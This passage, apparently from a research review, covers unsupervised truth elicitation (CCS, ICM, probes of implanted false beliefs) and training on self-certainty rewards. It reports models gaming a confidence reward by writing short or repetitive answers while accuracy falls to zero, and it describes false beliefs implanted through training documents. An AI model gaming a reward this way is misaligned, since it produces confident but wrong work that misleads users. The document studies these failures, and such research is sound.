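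They therefore also looked inside the model with a *Jacobian lens*, a version of the logit lens that first applies a fitted matrix $J_\ell$ to the hidden state:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell})\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before its output layer. The researchers counted how many of the ten most probable tokens were words such as "false" or "wrong". The table gives this count at the end of the tag, averaged over the middle layers of Qwen3-8B and its trained versions.

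| Model | Claim in the tag | Words indicating falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | The same claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe tagged claims | False | 0.013 |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows. A model trained on a falsehood still registers other falsehoods as false, but its reading for the one it learned is as low as the original model's reading for a true claim. The lens therefore seems to detect a conflict with what the model has learned, whether or not that is correct.

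The readings are less reliable for the model trained to believe tagged claims. Training greatly reduced its readings for untagged false statements too, so part of the drop for tagged claims isn't specific to believing them. The readings also didn't predict which claims the model would ever maintain after two rebuttals (AUROC 0.47), though the AUROC was 0.79 after the extra reward stage.

Training a model on a single false claim can also affect its unrelated judgments. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real. The average probability of "real" was 0.008 for the original model and 0.343 for the models trained on documents about one false claim. Implanted beliefs may therefore differ from falsehoods learned in pretraining, where the text often includes corrections as well as errors.

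Even so, these experiments show that a falsehood can fit a model's other beliefs well enough to pass many checks. This is also a problem for methods that search for truth by looking for consistent statements. A poor fit can expose a false law of gravity because the model has learned a lot of correct physics. Checking the fit is much less useful for detecting a false result of one vote in Kansas, because few of the model's other beliefs depend on that result.

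## Coherence used as a training target

In the experiments so far, researchers measured the coherence of answers that a model had already produced. They can also select for coherence, either by searching for the most consistent set of truth values or by rewarding a model for confident responses. Neither approach needs answers marked right or wrong, which are expensive to collect and may not exist for questions that people can't answer. A coherence score can rank answers if correct ones usually score higher, but to work as a training target, it must also be hard to raise without making the answers more correct.

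### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a truth probe using only the consistency between a statement and its negation, which can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and save the model's hidden state for each. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

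The probe then gives a probability $p^+$ that the "Yes" text is true and a probability $p^-$ that the "No" text is true. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all questions:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes it unless one of the probabilities is low. For the question about cats, the loss works out as follows:

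| $p^+$ ("Yes" is true) | $p^-$ ("No" is true) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although only the first of them classifies cats as mammals. Burns and colleagues chose whichever of the two directions was more accurate on the test set. They also describe a way to choose without labels.

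CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their preference for one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Adding wrongly answered examples to the prompt reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

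### Other features are consistent too

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can be consistent in this way. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes the first term $[h - h]^2 = 0$. One of its two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, even though its output depends only on the number of letters in the question.

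The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them or that a simple probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, then ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes distinguished positive reviews from negative ones with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, but many identified the added word every time.

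In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the one expressed in the review. With a T5 model trained to follow instructions, this result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

The distracting opinion doesn't have to appear in the text. In another test, the model had to classify the topic of a short description, and the prompt explained Alice's general attitude but didn't give her answers. A talk about the work, also called *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes her as an anti-capitalist who always gives wrong answers about companies and correct answers about everything else. About half the CCS probes learned her answers.

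Farquhar and colleagues also point out that consistency contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data varies most and has no consistency term, was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS when researchers applied it to the differences between the paired hidden states. Both methods seem to find whatever differs most within the pairs, which was often the truth in the original datasets. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble separating a model's knowledge from the views of a character it simulates, since a character's views can be just as consistent.

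Later papers call these distractions *salient non-truth features*. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove them by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts fall into different clusters, subtracting each cluster's average removes the difference between them. This works only if the distracting feature, not truth, determines the clusters.

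### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a richer kind of consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximize

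$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. It rises with the probability the model assigns to each example's label, given all the other examples and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labeled "True", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose there are two questions with two proposed answers each, and $\alpha$ is 1. If the labels follow the model's idea of correctness and each has a probability of 0.9 given the rest, the score is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. Labelling all four answers "True" might be easier to predict, at 0.99 each, which gives −0.04. But both questions would then have contradictory answers, and the formula counts each contradiction twice, once in each order, so the total falls to −4.04. Marking only the wrong answer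 "True" for both questions creates no contradiction, so only mutual predictability can rule that out.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a poor start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

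Training on these labels worked as well as training on the benchmark's own labels on two tasks: spotting false claims in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions (with Llama 3 70B), and judging solutions to GSM8K word problems (with Llama 3 8B). On a third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM did better than training on labels from human annotators. It also did as well as training on the true labels at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, with 80% accuracy compared with 60% for people.

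Wen and colleagues then used ICM instead of human labels to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about the same on average as an assistant trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standards more than correctness.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task they designed to be impossible for it. They paired poems and arbitrarily counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. ICM with Llama 70B did no better than guessing. The rule is coherent, and a model could easily apply it after seeing a few labelled examples. But nothing in the unlabelled poems favours it over other rules, so the search settles on the model's own idea of a good poem.

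Theory supports this explanation. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model:

$$\log_2 P(a_1 \mid s_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid s_2, a_1) + \dots$$

Here $a_1$ is the answer to question $s_1$, and so on. This is close to ICM's objective, but ICM predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones. A set of answers with a joint probability of $2^{-k}$ takes about $k$ bits to encode, so the most coherent set also has the shortest description under the model. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that favor short descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generated the true answers.

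Pretraining therefore supplies the supervision that ICM seems to do without. Maximizing coherence can recover the truth if the training text made it the simplest explanation of the answers, but should favour a misconception or an implanted falsehood if that is simpler. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) gives a separate reason for caution by showing that one natural worst-case method for making a model coherent can't in general guarantee that the model improves.

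### Tests with less convenient data

ICM and CCS had mostly succeeded on datasets where truth was the most prominent feature, true and false examples were balanced, and every question had an answer. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets without these advantages for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, principal component analysis and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and has similar accuracy, in which the model labels examples repeatedly, each time with its previous labels in the prompt.

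The test of salient features used one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem, with one of the two altered at random. When a character in the prompt agreed with the altered solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation reduced most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The loss seems to depend on how salient the feature is to the model.

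The methods also had difficulty recovering the less prominent of two features when the prompt asked for it. Canavan and colleagues used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were combinations of many principal-component probes. A user without correct labels would see confident, consistent answers about political leaning instead of accuracy.

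Imbalanced data had mixed effects. Training CCS only on incorrect GSM8K solutions worked about as well as training it on an even mix of correct and incorrect ones, or better, which surprised the researchers. CCS did much worse when it trained only on correct solutions. They also tested sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from these examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

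The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions middling ones, so the solutions would account for almost all the variation in scores. If the opinions received equally extreme scores, the solutions would account for only half. Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the solutions, but the solutions accounted for no more than 60% of the variation in any of these methods' scores, which means the opinions received scores almost as extreme as the solutions did.

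Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some of these tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic. They also didn't test methods that fine-tune the model on its own labels, as ICM does in its main results. The failures still matter because people would use these methods where they have no labels, and so couldn't tell when the methods had failed.

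### Self-certainty as the only reward

CCS and ICM look for consistency between statements. Reinforcement learning from internal feedback trains a model by rewarding its certainty or the agreement among its samples. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and a method called Intuitor, whose only reward is self-certainty, the distance between the model's token probabilities and a uniform distribution.

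Intuitor takes a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and replaces its usual reward for correct answers. In the main experiments, the model writes seven solutions to each problem. If $u_i$ is the self-certainty of solution $i$, its *advantage* is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u_1, \dots, u_7)}{\mathrm{std}(u_1, \dots, u_7)}$$

If three solutions have self-certainty of 14, 16 and 18, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A penalty discourages large changes from the model's original probabilities.

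Intuitor differs most clearly from training on correct answers when all the solutions the model samples for a problem are wrong. A correctness reward gives them all zero, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the problem. Self-certainty nearly always differs between solutions, so Intuitor trains the model towards the wrong solution it is most confident in.

Even so, the first results were good. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. LiveCodeBench tests programming, which was not part of the training.

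| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | (no training) | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct answer | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | (no training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

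Training for self-certainty came within four points of training on correct answers in mathematics, and it did better in programming. Rewarding agreement among samples, by treating the most common answer as correct, also worked nearly as well as rewarding the correct answer.

Before training, the smaller model produced repetitive text, so much of its improvement must come from learning to write a readable solution. It can't have learned grade-school arithmetic from its own confidence. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers from badly formatted ones and similarly found that most of the early improvement came from following instructions better, while reasoning improved only a little.

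### Certainty rises and accuracy falls

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with rewards for self-certainty and two forms of low entropy. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting point, though a Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics kept improving. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, became rarer. A model often has high entropy just before such words, so a reward for low entropy discourages them.

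Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found the same rise and fall in programming. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using four measures of certainty as rewards. With the best of these, the model reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, compared with 15.4% after 100 updates for a model rewarded for passing tests. But accuracy later levelled off or declined with all four measures, and with self-certainty it had fallen to 9.3% by update 200.

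The models learned to write short programs with little reasoning, which gave higher certainty. Their self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, and their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 after 100 updates. The model rewarded for passing tests still wrote about 5,300 tokens per response.

Jin and colleagues then compared the models' certainty about correct and incorrect programs. Training on self-certainty had raised certainty about both, and the two groups overlapped more than in the model rewarded for passing tests. This held for all four measures, including those the training had not directly rewarded. Because the model had become more confident overall, its confidence was a poorer guide to which programs worked.

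In October 2026, Lu, Yang and colleagues reported a more extreme case in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor on the MATH dataset. Between updates 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. Accuracy also reached zero in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy with Intuitor fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

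One of their examples shows that a model can become more certain without correcting an error. The problem required the divisors of 284. The fully trained model calculated that 284/2 = 142, then listed and rechecked the divisors several times but left out 142 each time. The self-certainty of its response was 101.60, up from 93.74 for the version that scored best on validation problems.

### Why the correlation weakens

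Part of the explanation is that the training removes the variation that made certainty informative. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed rewards based on certainty and on sample agreement, and found that they all *sharpen* the model's initial distribution, making its most likely answers even more likely.

Agreement between samples is the simplest example. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 70% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time. Sampling once per question yields 61 right answers on average (0.7 × 70 + 0.4 × 30). Before training, the model's most common answer has 70% agreement when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, so agreement perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

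If training now rewards the most common answer to each question until the model always gives it, accuracy rises from 61% to 70%, because the model no longer gives other answers on the 70 questions where the most common one is right. On the other 30, it now gives the same wrong answer every time, so these answers have become self-consistent errors. Agreement is 100% on every question. In terms of Bayes' theorem, the shares of right and wrong answers that are coherent, $c$ and $w$, are both 1, so coherence is no longer evidence that an answer is correct.

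Sharpening explains why accuracy stops rising and why certainty loses its value, but not why accuracy falls to zero. For that to happen, the model's certainty has to rise in ways that have little to do with its answer. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so easy text raises it. If a 100-token solution has an average of 15, adding 100 tokens of repetition at 20 raises the average to 17.5 and leaves the answer unchanged. Lu and colleagues found that repetition did increase, with the most frequent word making up 9.1% of the average response at Intuitor's best point and 11.5% at the end.

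When researchers use certainty to choose among finished responses, they can only pick one that the original model was likely to write. Few of those responses are extremely short or repetitive, so certainty mostly distinguishes between ordinary attempts. Training removes this limit because each update makes the most certain responses more common, and the next batch comes from the changed model. The reward can soon favour responses that were too rare to affect the original correlation. Kim and Kim's finding that certainty scores mostly measure local fluency suggests that it is easy to raise certainty without making responses more correct.

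The penalty for moving away from the original model should slow this process, but it doesn't stop it. Zhang et al. used the same penalty strength as the original Intuitor experiments and still saw accuracy decline. He et al. found that the timing of a model's collapse depended more on its initial preferences than on the choice of method and settings.

### Repairs

Lu and colleagues tried to make self-certainty harder to exploit. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), replaces the single average with a series of comparisons:

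1. Sort the tokens of each response from most to least certain, and average them in ten windows that run from the top of the ranking to the bottom.
2. Compare the response with each of the others for the same problem. It wins a comparison if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. Give it a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it doesn't.
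4. Leave out responses that are too short, and skip any problem where all the rewards are equal.

Extreme certainty on a few easy tokens is no longer enough for a response to win, because its least certain tokens also have to compare well. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The figures for SIF are from the end of training, and those for the other methods are from the point where they did best on validation problems.

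| Model | Untrained | Intuitor | Most common answer | SIF | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF beat Intuitor on all three models, even though Intuitor's training was stopped at its best point. SIF also beat training on correct answers on the two Qwen models. That second result is surprising enough to need replication, particularly since it didn't hold on Llama.

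Simpler changes helped less. Excluding responses under 550 tokens, SIF's threshold, reduced Intuitor's late decline but also lowered its peak accuracy from 69.7% to 69.2%. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses and 0 to the rest raised peak accuracy from 73.4% to 75.9%, but accuracy then fell to 6.1%. Vigor, an earlier 2026 method that rewards a quantity computed from the model's gradients, left Llama less accurate than before training.

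SIF still rewards relative certainty, so it may postpone the problem instead of solving it. The responses it kept were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the full batch early in training, but only 2.2 points more accurate by the end. SIF's accuracy also fell by about four points between the middle and the end of training, while Intuitor's fell by 44.

Another remedy is to use evidence that doesn't come from the model's confidence. He et al. tested self-verification on problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Accuracy kept improving without the collapse they saw with internal rewards, though they call this evidence preliminary. It fits the broader argument in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

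### When such training helps

He et al. conclude that internal rewards work when a model's initial confidence matches correctness and fail badly when it doesn't. The example with 100 questions shows why. Full sharpening replaces the accuracy of a single sample with the accuracy of the model's most frequent answers, so the possible gain is the difference between the two, which was nine points in the example. If the most frequent answer had been right on only 40 of the questions, with the same percentages as before, sharpening would have lowered accuracy from 52% to 40%.

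The model's answers must also vary enough for training to sharpen them. If the model already gave its most frequent answer 95% of the time, and that answer was right on the same 70 questions, training could raise accuracy only from 68% to 70%. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found large gains in base models, which have had only pretraining and usually have high entropy, but little or no gain in versions trained to follow instructions. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 0.2 points from Intuitor.

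Anyone considering this kind of training could estimate its benefit by comparing the accuracy of a majority vote with that of single samples on a small set of questions with known answers. He et al. propose another indicator, the number of updates before a model collapses under an internal reward, and find that it predicts how much the model would gain from training on verified answers.

The amount of training data also matters. He and colleagues found that training on small sets of questions avoided collapse, even when the answers the model initially favoured were all wrong. They recommend internal rewards for *test-time training*, in which a model adapts to the particular questions it has to answer. Small training sets helped less in programming. When Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of one LiveCodeBench version, the decline came later, but with self-certainty as the reward,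 accuracy on those problems still fell from 16% to 10%.

Stopping training on certainty early is safer. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them for 40 more updates with a reward for passing tests. The model taken from update 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as one rewarded for passing tests from the beginning (15.4%), while the model taken from update 105 reached only 12.0%. With two of the other certainty measures, starting late lowered the result by less than half a point. So a short period of training on certainty could save some of the work of writing tests, but it did not produce a better final model.
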